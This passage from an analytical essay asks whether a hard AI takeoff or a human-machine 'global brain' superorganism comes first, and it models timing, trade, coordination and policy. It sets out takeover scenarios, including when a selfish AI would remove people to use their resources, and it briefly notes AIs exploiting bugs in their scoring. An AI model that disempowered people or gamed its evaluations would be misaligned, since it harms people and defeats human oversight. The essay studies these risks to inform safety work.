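If *k* is 0.5, the network has practically won, because the AI needs almost two centuries to catch up and is barely growing by then. If *k* is 1.5, the AI catches up after 18 years, two years before its ability becomes infinite in the equation. Without the network, all twenty years would come after the AI had caught up. So a stronger world gets more warning before the AI overtakes it, but less time to adapt afterwards.

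The network would presumably keep improving, which would lengthen the delay, but the AI's makers would also have better tools and more money. If these doubled *c*, the 18 years would shrink to nine. Heylighen also allowed for a takeoff inside the network. In his FAQ for Principia Cybernetica, he saw no obstacle in principle to giving the web's own algorithms the ability to monitor and improve themselves, though he said people would have to stop this from developing in ways they didn't want. A superorganism would therefore not undermine the argument for recursive self-improvement, and might well make such improvement easier to achieve.

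If the global superorganism came first, it would do more damage to the premise that gains stay inside one project, since members of a close network would copy each other's discoveries quickly. It would also make a secret takeoff harder. Heylighen suggested that the global brain could gather reports of infections or pollution from people and sensors everywhere, find the trend and alert whoever could act. The same system might detect a project that was buying far more chips than it admitted, or thousands of rented computers all working for one unknown customer.

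Noticing an AI is easier than stopping it. Heylighen wrote that the intelligent web "only gives advice, which you can take or leave", and Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about the Earthweb. Heylighen thought the wider community could still adopt binding rules, perhaps through an international body like the World Wide Web Consortium. But that consortium publishes technical standards and can't switch off a data centre. Unless the superorganism could make its members act, it would be little better than today's governments at stopping an AI that moved fast enough.

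### Stiegler's brainbox

Marc Stiegler thought the network might not need to stop the AI. In a story he told in 2001, a "brainbox" joins the Earthweb, the network of betting markets from his novel, because joining is profitable. Peter Voss, who was on the EXTRO-5 panel with him that year, replied that a superintelligence would not stay a minor player.

Stiegler and Voss could both be right, at different times. A new AI needs things that other people own, and in a market it can earn the money to buy them. But a member who keeps winning bets keeps getting richer. Suppose the AI starts with a thousandth of all the money, and everyone else's holdings stay the same. If its money grows by 20 per cent a year, it will have half of the total after 38 years. If its money doubles every year, it will have half after ten. The AI would then have reached the outcome Voss expected without breaking any rules,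 even though it joined for the reason Stiegler gave.

At least one supporter of the global brain agreed with Voss about size. SSEC's *Large Machines in the Global Brain*, a slide from a talk, predicts that the network's largest nodes must ultimately be machines, whose size will give them a strong influence on its values. It adds that people are right to fear such power, given how long they have struggled for a say in what society values.

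### When would trade stop paying?

Stiegler's story depends on trade continuing to benefit both sides after the AI has become much more able than its partners. Economists' standard reason to expect this is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do either 1,000 units of research or 10 interviews, while a person can do one unit of research or one interview. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 100 units of research for each interview, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person anything between 1 and 100 units of research for an interview, both gain. These trade-offs would stay the same if the AI became a million times better at both tasks, so the size of its lead does not end comparative advantage.

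But the gain shrinks as the AI gets faster. At first, the person's interview saves the AI six minutes. After the millionfold improvement, it saves about a third of a millisecond, and asking would take the AI longer than that. If the AI needs one second to arrange and check the work, it stops gaining from trade once it interviews 3,600 times as fast as the person, even if the person works for almost nothing.

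This is roughly why people don't trade with ants. Ants could do many useful jobs for us, but we can't explain the jobs to them. Grace (2023) makes this point against the common explanation that ants have nothing we want. People and AIs can talk to each other, so the comparison is less gloomy than it first sounds. But Grace accepts that people may one day be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us.

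A bigger problem is that comparative advantage assumes both sides are there. The forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage shows who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid. Horses kept their comparative advantage when cars arrived, but since 1890 their number has fallen by 40 per cent worldwide and by 90 per cent in Europe.

A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* described where the limit lies. If AIs could do everything people do with fewer resources, it would make more sense to spend the resources that keep people alive on running more AIs. To write this as a formula, let *h* be what a person's work is worth to the AI in a year, and *a* what the AI could produce in that year with the land and energy the person uses. Let *f* be the cost of removing the person, including any fight, averaged over the years in which the AI would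 benefit. A completely selfish AI leaves the person alone only if

h + f > a

The world uses about 18 trillion watts, or 2,200 watts a person, which is enough to run one or two of today's AI chips with their cooling. So if an AI could remove people at no loss to itself, they would be worth keeping only while they did more for it than one or two chips could. People would fall below that threshold long before the AI was 3,600 times as good as a person at everything. The threshold would also rise if the AI wanted more energy. An AI that wanted all the sunlight reaching Earth would give up 21 million watts for each person it left in place, almost ten thousand times as much.

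Another reply was that the commenter's argument depends heavily on its "if", because an AI can be better than people at a narrowly defined job without being able to replace them. The economist Pascual Restrepo offers a different reason for hope. In the model in his paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025), computers take over all the work that growth depends on, but may leave some of the rest to people. As Fortune (2026) puts it, most of what people do isn't important enough to bother replacing. Wages in the model settle at the value of the computing power that could do the same work. If the world's computers could do 99 times as much as all its workers, people would earn 1 per cent of total income, and this share would keep falling as the number of computers grew. People would still trade, but they would have little influence on where the economy went, and they would still need somebody to leave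 them enough land and energy to live on.

An AI wouldn't do that just because it would lose very little. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, calculates that a superintelligence that had enclosed the Sun would give up 0.000000045 per cent of its energy income by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because you ask. The comparison isn't quite fair, because giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost Arnault over three times his fortune, whereas the superintelligence would have only one Earth to spare. But Yudkowsky is right that a small loss is not in itself a reason to accept it. The AI would have to care about people at least slightly, and trade can't make it care.

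That leaves *f*, the losses from a fight. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people and AIs with no legal relationship would each do best to disempower or destroy the other, despite heavy losses. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides could make many small deals, and peace would then be worth more than winning. In the thread *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether such AIs would soon own everything. One of the two writers replied that much depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. Comparative advantage alone would not be enough, for the reasons above.

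If the superorganism came first, courts and police backed by the whole network could ensure that even a very capable AI would lose a lot by stealing, so *f* would be high and Stiegler's brainbox might keep its bargain for a long time. After a hard takeoff, *f* would be close to zero, and property rights would protect people only if the AI chose to respect them.

### What a takeoff would leave of the global brain

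Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, still expected superhuman intelligence to extend across all people and their artefacts, with no central AI system in charge. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The superorganism* rejects the fear of a totalitarian or Borg-like collective partly because the superorganism is mostly a continuation of existing trends. If one AI came to exceed everyone else combined, Heylighen's expectation would be false and those trends would no longer be a guide.

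A takeoff shared by many AIs would be different, because no single part would control the whole. People might still have lost control, for example through Schneider's megasystem control problem, in which nobody is responsible for how competing companies' AIs interact. While people are the only ones who could be in charge, it is easy to confuse having nobody in charge with having people in charge.

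Heylighen's belief that the network needs people as its senses and hands would remain true for longer. A mind can improve within weeks if it runs on existing computers, but somebody has to build the robots. Until then, even a superintelligence would need people to mend power lines and work in laboratories, and would have to pay, persuade or threaten them. But in the 2011 interview, published by IEET, a technology think tank, Heylighen counted automatic sensors and devices among the network's senses and hands, as well as people with smartphones, and each new device leaves a little less for people to do.

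Heylighen made his boldest claim in the FAQ in 2000: "Control will always remain in human hands." One of his two arguments was that the global brain consists of what people do, so it would cease to exist if they stopped using it. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that nobody can stay out without falling behind. If that is right, people could switch the network off only by all leaving together, which is very hard to organise. After a hard takeoff, even that might not work, since the AI could keep the machines running without any users.

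Turchin's other argument was that evolution builds on what works, so it would be "anti-evolutionary" to throw the human brain away. But evolution can keep a part without leaving it in control. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, were once free-living bacteria. They have survived inside other cells for more than a billion years, but can no longer live on their own. In Turchin's own theory, a metasystem transition puts the old top level under the control of a new one. His argument therefore makes people more likely to survive the next transition, but less likely to be in control after it.

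A takeoff could also leave a few people in control, if the AI did what its owners wanted. A company that ruled the world through an obedient AI would fit Heylighen's wording, but he meant that the people who make up the network would control it together.

### Would it still be a superorganism?

Suppose one AI ran the network and kept people in it. A metasystem transition, as Turchin and Joslyn define it, needs a new mechanism that controls the level below, and the AI would be that mechanism. Such a society would meet the definition better than today's humanity does, especially if the AI also decided how many people there should be. On their list of transitions in Principia Cybernetica, culture is the control of human thinking, and an AI that controlled culture would be the next entry. They did not expect this, and when they discussed computers, they remarked that the human user is always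 at the top of the hierarchy and so need not be mentioned.

The AI would also remove some old objections to calling society an organism. Heylighen and Campbell report that William Powers denied that societies control anything, because he thought a control system needs a goal, a sensor, an effector that acts on the world, and something that compares the sensor's reading with the goal. A society run by an AI would have all four parts, with the AI providing the goal and the comparison. The AI could also catch free riders who escape neighbours and police. So a hard takeoff might strengthen the claim that humanity can become as tightly integrated as an animal.

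It would do so by sacrificing the freedom and creativity that Turchin, who had lived under totalitarian rule, cared about most. In the 1993 note for Principia Cybernetica, he, Heylighen and Joslyn called free will an "inviolable foundation" of any higher being that people might form. People conscripted by an AI would be part of a metasystem, as conscripts in an army are, but not of the superorganism these three hoped for. Even a gentle AI that let people leave would not meet the condition set by the organisers of the Brussels workshop, because the intelligence would no longer come from many people and machines.

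### Orders that mix the two

Goertzel expected the AI and the network to help each other. In IEET's *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013), the AI he had proposed as the network's global workspace lets the network pursue explicit goals and learns from everyone on it. Eventually it might become a "global AI nanny" that helps society watch its own behaviour for dangers. For this to last, the AI must be clever enough to direct the network's attention but still need the network. An AI that directs everyone's attention also has a good deal of control over them, so Goertzel's plan gives up part of Heylighen's first premise from the start.

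Goertzel expected the network to be an incubator for AI minds, and history to split in two once some of them left. The minds that stayed would advance only modestly, because people can absorb change only so fast and can change only so much while remaining human. He saw no clear reason why the split would have to destroy humanity.

The split would have to last even as the gap in ability between the two groups grew rapidly. If the AIs that stay double in ability every year and the ones that leave double every month, the ones that left would be about four million times as capable after two years. By then, nobody could make them keep a promise. Goertzel must assume that they would either find what they need elsewhere or care enough about people to leave Earth alone.

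Goertzel comes closer to Heylighen's view in quotations from a later book. He expects the global brain itself to become superintelligent, rather than any individual AI, and thinks a machine takeover would look very different if people were slowly becoming the machines. He also describes a "mindplex", a group of minds that can put thoughts into one another, borrow each other's goals, or merge and separate again. Machines could presumably join such a group long before people could, so even a slow transition might leave people on the edge of the network.

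In Heylighen's own version, technical parts gradually take over from biological ones, and no separate rival to humanity appears. The process might begin with wearable computers and implants. A software agent that had spent years learning how its owner thinks might carry on after the owner's death. In the 1993 note, he and his colleagues imagined hybrids of brain tissue and electronics that survive the death of any biological part. They accepted that the persons who evolve from us might be as different from us as we are from viruses. Humans could keep control by this route, but only if those beings still count as human.

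Heylighen also has to assume that people will be augmented and never simply bypassed, which is why his S-shaped curve of progress matters. He thought progress was already levelling off because people were so overwhelmed by change that they had become less creative, though he called this experience "decidedly subjective". That explanation works only while people do the inventing. If AIs do it, overwhelmed people may slow the *use* of new technology but not its invention. An S-curve is also compatible with a hard takeoff, since an AI could improve rapidly for a week and then stop at the limits of its hardware. Heylighen's argument needs the curve to flatten while the technical parts of the network still depend on the biological ones.

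The table below shows how each order would affect the main premises. The hard takeoff case assumes that a single AI exceeds everyone else combined.

| Premise | If the superorganism comes first | If a hard takeoff comes first |
|---|---|---|
| An AI's gains speed up its next gains | Strengthened, because its makers have better tools and more money | Confirmed |
| Gains stay inside one project | Weakened, because discoveries spread faster | Confirmed |
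| One AI can exceed everyone else combined | Weakened, because the others are more able | Confirmed |
| Nobody can stop the AI in time | Weakened if the network can act, otherwise little changed | Strengthened |
| Trade gives a selfish AI reason to leave people in place | Strengthened while a fight would be costly | Weakened, then broken once machines make better use of the same resources |
| No component controls the whole | Confirmed at first, then weakened if machines become the largest nodes | Broken |
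| The network needs people as senses and hands | Weakened gradually by new sensors and robots | Weakened, then broken once robots are cheap enough |
| Control remains in human hands | Open, because it depends on who can still leave or change the network | Broken, unless the AI obeys people |
| Something can keep free riders in check | Confirmed | Strengthened, because the AI can watch everyone |
| People join freely | Weakened if nobody can afford to stay out | Broken, unless the AI allows a choice |

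## What would change the order?

Suppose that a hard takeoff has the same chance of happening in every year, and that the superorganism also has a constant chance of its own. If the yearly rates are *a* for the takeoff and *b* for the superorganism, and the two are independent, the takeoff comes first with probability

a/(a + b)

If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.10, the average wait is 20 years for the takeoff and 10 years for the superorganism, and the takeoff has a one-in-three chance of coming first.

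Suppose a better network speeds up AI research, raising *a* to 0.15. The takeoff then comes first with a probability of 60 per cent, even though nothing has slowed the superorganism. Progress towards the superorganism has brought the takeoff forward, much as Yudkowsky expected when he called the Earthweb a way-station. If the boost comes only after five years, the probability falls to 46 per cent, because the superorganism may have arrived by then.

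Doubling both rates would make both transitions happen sooner but wouldn't change the probability that one comes before the other. A factor therefore changes the order only if it affects one rate more than the other.

The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves a lot out. Self-improvement that feeds on itself wouldn't have a constant rate, and a superorganism would form gradually, not on a particular day. The rates aren't independent, since both depend on factors such as the supply of chips. The formula also assumes that at least one transition will eventually happen. Adding a yearly rate of 0.05 for a catastrophe or lasting ban that prevents both would lower the original one third to a quarter.

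Averages can also mislead. Suppose we don't know whether a hard takeoff is possible, and think *a* is equally likely to be 0.10 or zero. The average is still 0.05, but the takeoff now has only a one-in-four chance of coming first.

### Google DeepMind's four routes

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind report on how AI might get from the level of a typical person to superintelligence. Legg and Hutter, who proposed the universal measure of intelligence, co-wrote it. By the report's standard, a superintelligence should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The date matters because experts with later technology could build a superintelligence and use it to win.

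The report describes four routes and the frictions most likely to slow each one:

| Route | How it would work | Main frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models, more data and more computing power | Cost, chips and energy; too little good data; limits of present methods; no good test of general ability above the human level |
| New paradigms | Methods very different from today's | New ideas get harder to find and may prove themselves only at large scale |
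| Agent collectives | Many AI agents working together, as in a company or a market | Every extra agent needs computing power and energy; large groups need more organising |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up AI research | Training and experiments take time and chips; returns diminish; AIs exploit flaws in the tests |

Genewein and colleagues say that the routes don't block each other, that progress will probably happen on several at once, and that gains on one may speed up the rest. Such a speedup is the same effect as the network raising *a*.

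The last two routes match the two transitions only loosely. DeepMind's collectives consist of AI agents and don't need people, so they could become superintelligent without becoming Heylighen's superorganism. The report also describes recursive improvement inside a collective, where specialisation frees resources for more agents and finer specialisation. If one company owned all the agents, this could be a hard takeoff. Better collectives can therefore raise either rate, depending on who belongs to them and who owns them.

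One friction, the "abstraction barrier", would clearly hurt a lone AI more than a group. An AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues, who use the term, doubt that a model trained only on what people knew before Newton could arrive at general relativity. If they are right, single AIs might stay near the human level while groups of them went further, and new concepts would come only as fast as experiments in the physical world allowed. But the argument rests mainly on a thought experiment. AI's new theorems don't settle the question, because the report counts them as discoveries within concepts that people supplied.

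### Returns to research

The strength of the feedback from better software to faster research, *r*, could change *a* more than any other factor. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, the point above which progress speeds up even without new chips.

One reason they disagree is that nobody knows how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is close to zero, researchers and computers are like drivers and lorries, and hiring more drivers achieves nothing without more lorries. The higher σ is, the more easily researchers and computers can replace each other.

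To see how much this matters, let *L* be research labour, *C* computing power and *R* the pace of research, with equal weights and everything starting at 1:

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows the pace as AI adds labour, with *C* held at 1. The entries for σ = 0 and σ = 1 are the formula's limits at those values.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
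|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ with two models and got opposite results. In their main model, labour easily replaces computing power. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments behind the best AI systems, σ is about zero, meaning labour can barely replace computing power. Both estimates are uncertain because the data on wages and research computing were limited.

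Anthropic's pace doubled without faster growth in its computing power, which is hard to reconcile with a σ of exactly zero. But the doubling fits the second row, where the pace doubles and then stops rising, as well as it fits the rows with no limit.

People could also become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress that lets AIs do more research on the same chips from progress that lets them take over tasks only people could do before. If research needs a fixed amount of every task, and people must still do a tenth of the work, then unlimited copies of the same AI would make research at most ten times as fast, even if everyone moved to the tasks that AI couldn't do. The paper's model leaves out any shortage of computing power for training and experiments, so it deals only with when AI could replace the researchers.

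A fast loop also needs a fast way to tell whether each new version is better. Genewein and colleagues think recursive improvement could stall or go wrong without one, because AIs under pressure to score well find the bugs in the scoring. This probably lowers *a* more than *b*. A network of people would have the same problem with automatic scores, but it would have time to wait and see what worked.

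### Chips and power

Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. They calculate this by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. If investment stopped growing, the product would fall from about 11 to 4.5.

A chip shortage would slow both transitions. Each extra AI agent needs its own computing power, so large collectives can grow only as fast as the supply. An AI company can partly make up for missing chips by improving its software, if σ is high enough. But Heylighen's network also includes eight billion human brains, which don't need chips. A severe and lasting shortage would therefore probably favour the superorganism.

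With a milder shortage, the order might depend more on who gets the chips. Keeping chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, according to research that the DeepMind report cites. Training that many people takes years. A company whose AI systems were good researchers could run 20 times as many copies within hours by taking chips from other work, such as serving its customers. Its research would speed up while everyone else had less AI to use.

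Perhaps the clearest way for the superorganism to come first is for the best AI to stop improving while the cost of running it keeps falling. Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then use AI that only the richest companies can afford now, so *b* could keep rising after *a* had fallen close to zero. Past trends are well documented, but extrapolating them ten years ahead is much less certain.

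### The cost of coordination

If every member of a group has to deal with every other member, eight members form 28 pairs and 32 members form 496. Eight billion people would form about 32 billion billion.

Small experiments show that coordination can get harder as groups of agents grow. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of up to 32 agents build web applications. The number of tokens (pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per agent fell as groups grew to about eight agents, then rose. Token counts don't measure quality, and the agents ran on a fairly old model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) also found that communication overhead grew faster than the number of agents, in groups of up to nine.

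A coordinator can avoid much of this loss. In Zhang, Ji and colleagues' *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), one agent reads a summary of all the results so far and gives each of the others a specific experiment to run. This coordinator used less than 0.6 per cent of the tokens and at most 2.3 per cent of the money spent on models. Fifteen workers finished 6.6 to 7.3 times as fast as one, a little under half the ideal fifteenfold gain. Without the coordinator's assignments, workers kept building the same feature. In one run of a competing system, agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and used no tools in 98 per cent of the last 1,500 sessions.

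So far, easy coordination works for similar AIs under one controller, on tasks that a program can score. An AI company can use this for its own research. A worldwide network is also limited by how fast people can act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold speed-up in technology to a century in which everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. On this evidence, better coordination raises *a* at least as much as *b*. Most of the experiments are small, so I put little weight on the difference.

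Tools designed for people could have the opposite effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI that helps groups make decisions and reach deals, and deploying it widely before an explosion begins.

### How far ahead is the leader?

A single project can pull away only if others are slow to copy it. The best public evidence on this comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score.

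| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model and trailed by 93 days. Its lag had grown since its release because the lag increases by a day every day until a better open model appears.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they could complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's newer figure for the best public models is a doubling every 3.6 months, so the leaders may no longer be improving more slowly than open models.

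How much a three-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, a model with a 93-day lead is 1.8 times as able as the one behind it. If ability doubled every two weeks, the same lead would make it about 100 times as able. So today's lag is good evidence against one project pulling away while AI improves at its current pace, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once a takeoff had begun.

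Laboratories' private models make the true gap larger. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and outsiders have no regular measurement of how much earlier. If the best internal model were three months ahead of the public ones, the total lead over open models would be about six months, or a factor of 3.2 at the current rate of doubling. Keeping a model private also stops competitors from training on its answers. A growing internal gap would therefore strongly favour a hard takeoff, though it has the least public evidence of the factors discussed here.

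Fast copying therefore lowers *a*, but it does less for *b*, since ten equally good AI companies don't add up to a superorganism.

### Rules

A rule can slow one route more than the other. Limits on how people use AI would mostly delay the network, while limits on using AI for AI research would mostly delay the takeoff.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule of the second kind. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve AI more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After developing a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. The public could have the model during the wait, since only that one use is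 restricted. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

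We can put such delays into the model of competing rates. If a rule prevents any takeoff for *D* years, the superorganism has that long to arrive first, and the probability that the takeoff wins becomes

e^(−bD) × a/(a + b)

With *a* at 0.15 and *b* at 0.10, the probability starts at 60 per cent. A two-month delay lowers it to 59 per cent, a five-month delay to 58, and a ten-year delay to 22. A delay of a few months therefore hardly changes the order, unless something in those months makes the superorganism much more likely.

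The wait could affect the *speed* of a takeoff much more. Requiring at least 60 days between generations of AI would allow only about six generations a year, compared with 13 at four weeks each, the pace in OpenAI's example of a critical threshold. A takeoff that needed several generations could no longer happen within weeks, so it would be softer. But this works only if every leading company obeys the rule, a takeoff needs more than one generation, and companies can't avoid the rule by making many small improvements.

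Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of 14 days, which Amodei said could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland estimates that if companies kept this up throughout a takeoff, it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, which would probably require an agreement with China because the American lead is too short. Of the policies discussed here, only a slowdown that long would give the superorganism much more time to arrive first.

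### Signs to watch

Several of these factors are at least partly visible from outside. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how much AI contributes to its own development and how group intelligence grows with the number of agents. They also considered defining superintelligence as a system that performs as well alone as with a large group of people. They rejected this definition, partly because people would still have to direct the system towards work they found worthwhile, but such performance would still be a useful sign.

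| What to watch | Result that favours a hard takeoff first | Result that favours a superorganism first |
|---|---|---|
| A company's pace of AI progress while its computing power grows no faster | Keeps rising | Rises once and levels off |
| AI research tasks that only people can do | Almost disappear | Remain and hold up the rest |
| Lead over open-weight models, measured in doublings of ability | Grows | Stays below about one doubling |
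| The best new models | Companies keep them for their own research | The public gets them within weeks |
| New chips | Most go to companies' internal research | Most serve outside users |
| Large groups of agents | Work best as similar AIs under one controller | Work best when they include people and AIs from many organisations |
| Adding experts to the best AI system | Makes no difference | Clearly improves the results |
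| Waiting periods before AI helps build its successor | Companies avoid or abandon them | Governments lengthen them and other countries join |
| Plans produced by a worldwide network | Remain advice that members ignore when it suits them | Members carry them out even when some would prefer not to |

Only a few of these signs provide much evidence about *b*. If a company's progress levels off, the superorganism has more time, but it still has to form. The last row is the most direct evidence that it is forming.

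A shrinking gap between open models and the best public closed models is good evidence against a hard takeoff only if leading companies are still releasing their best models promptly. Raschka's method leaves out closed models that the public can't use. If companies stopped releasing their best models, it would show open models catching up, even though the real lead might be growing.
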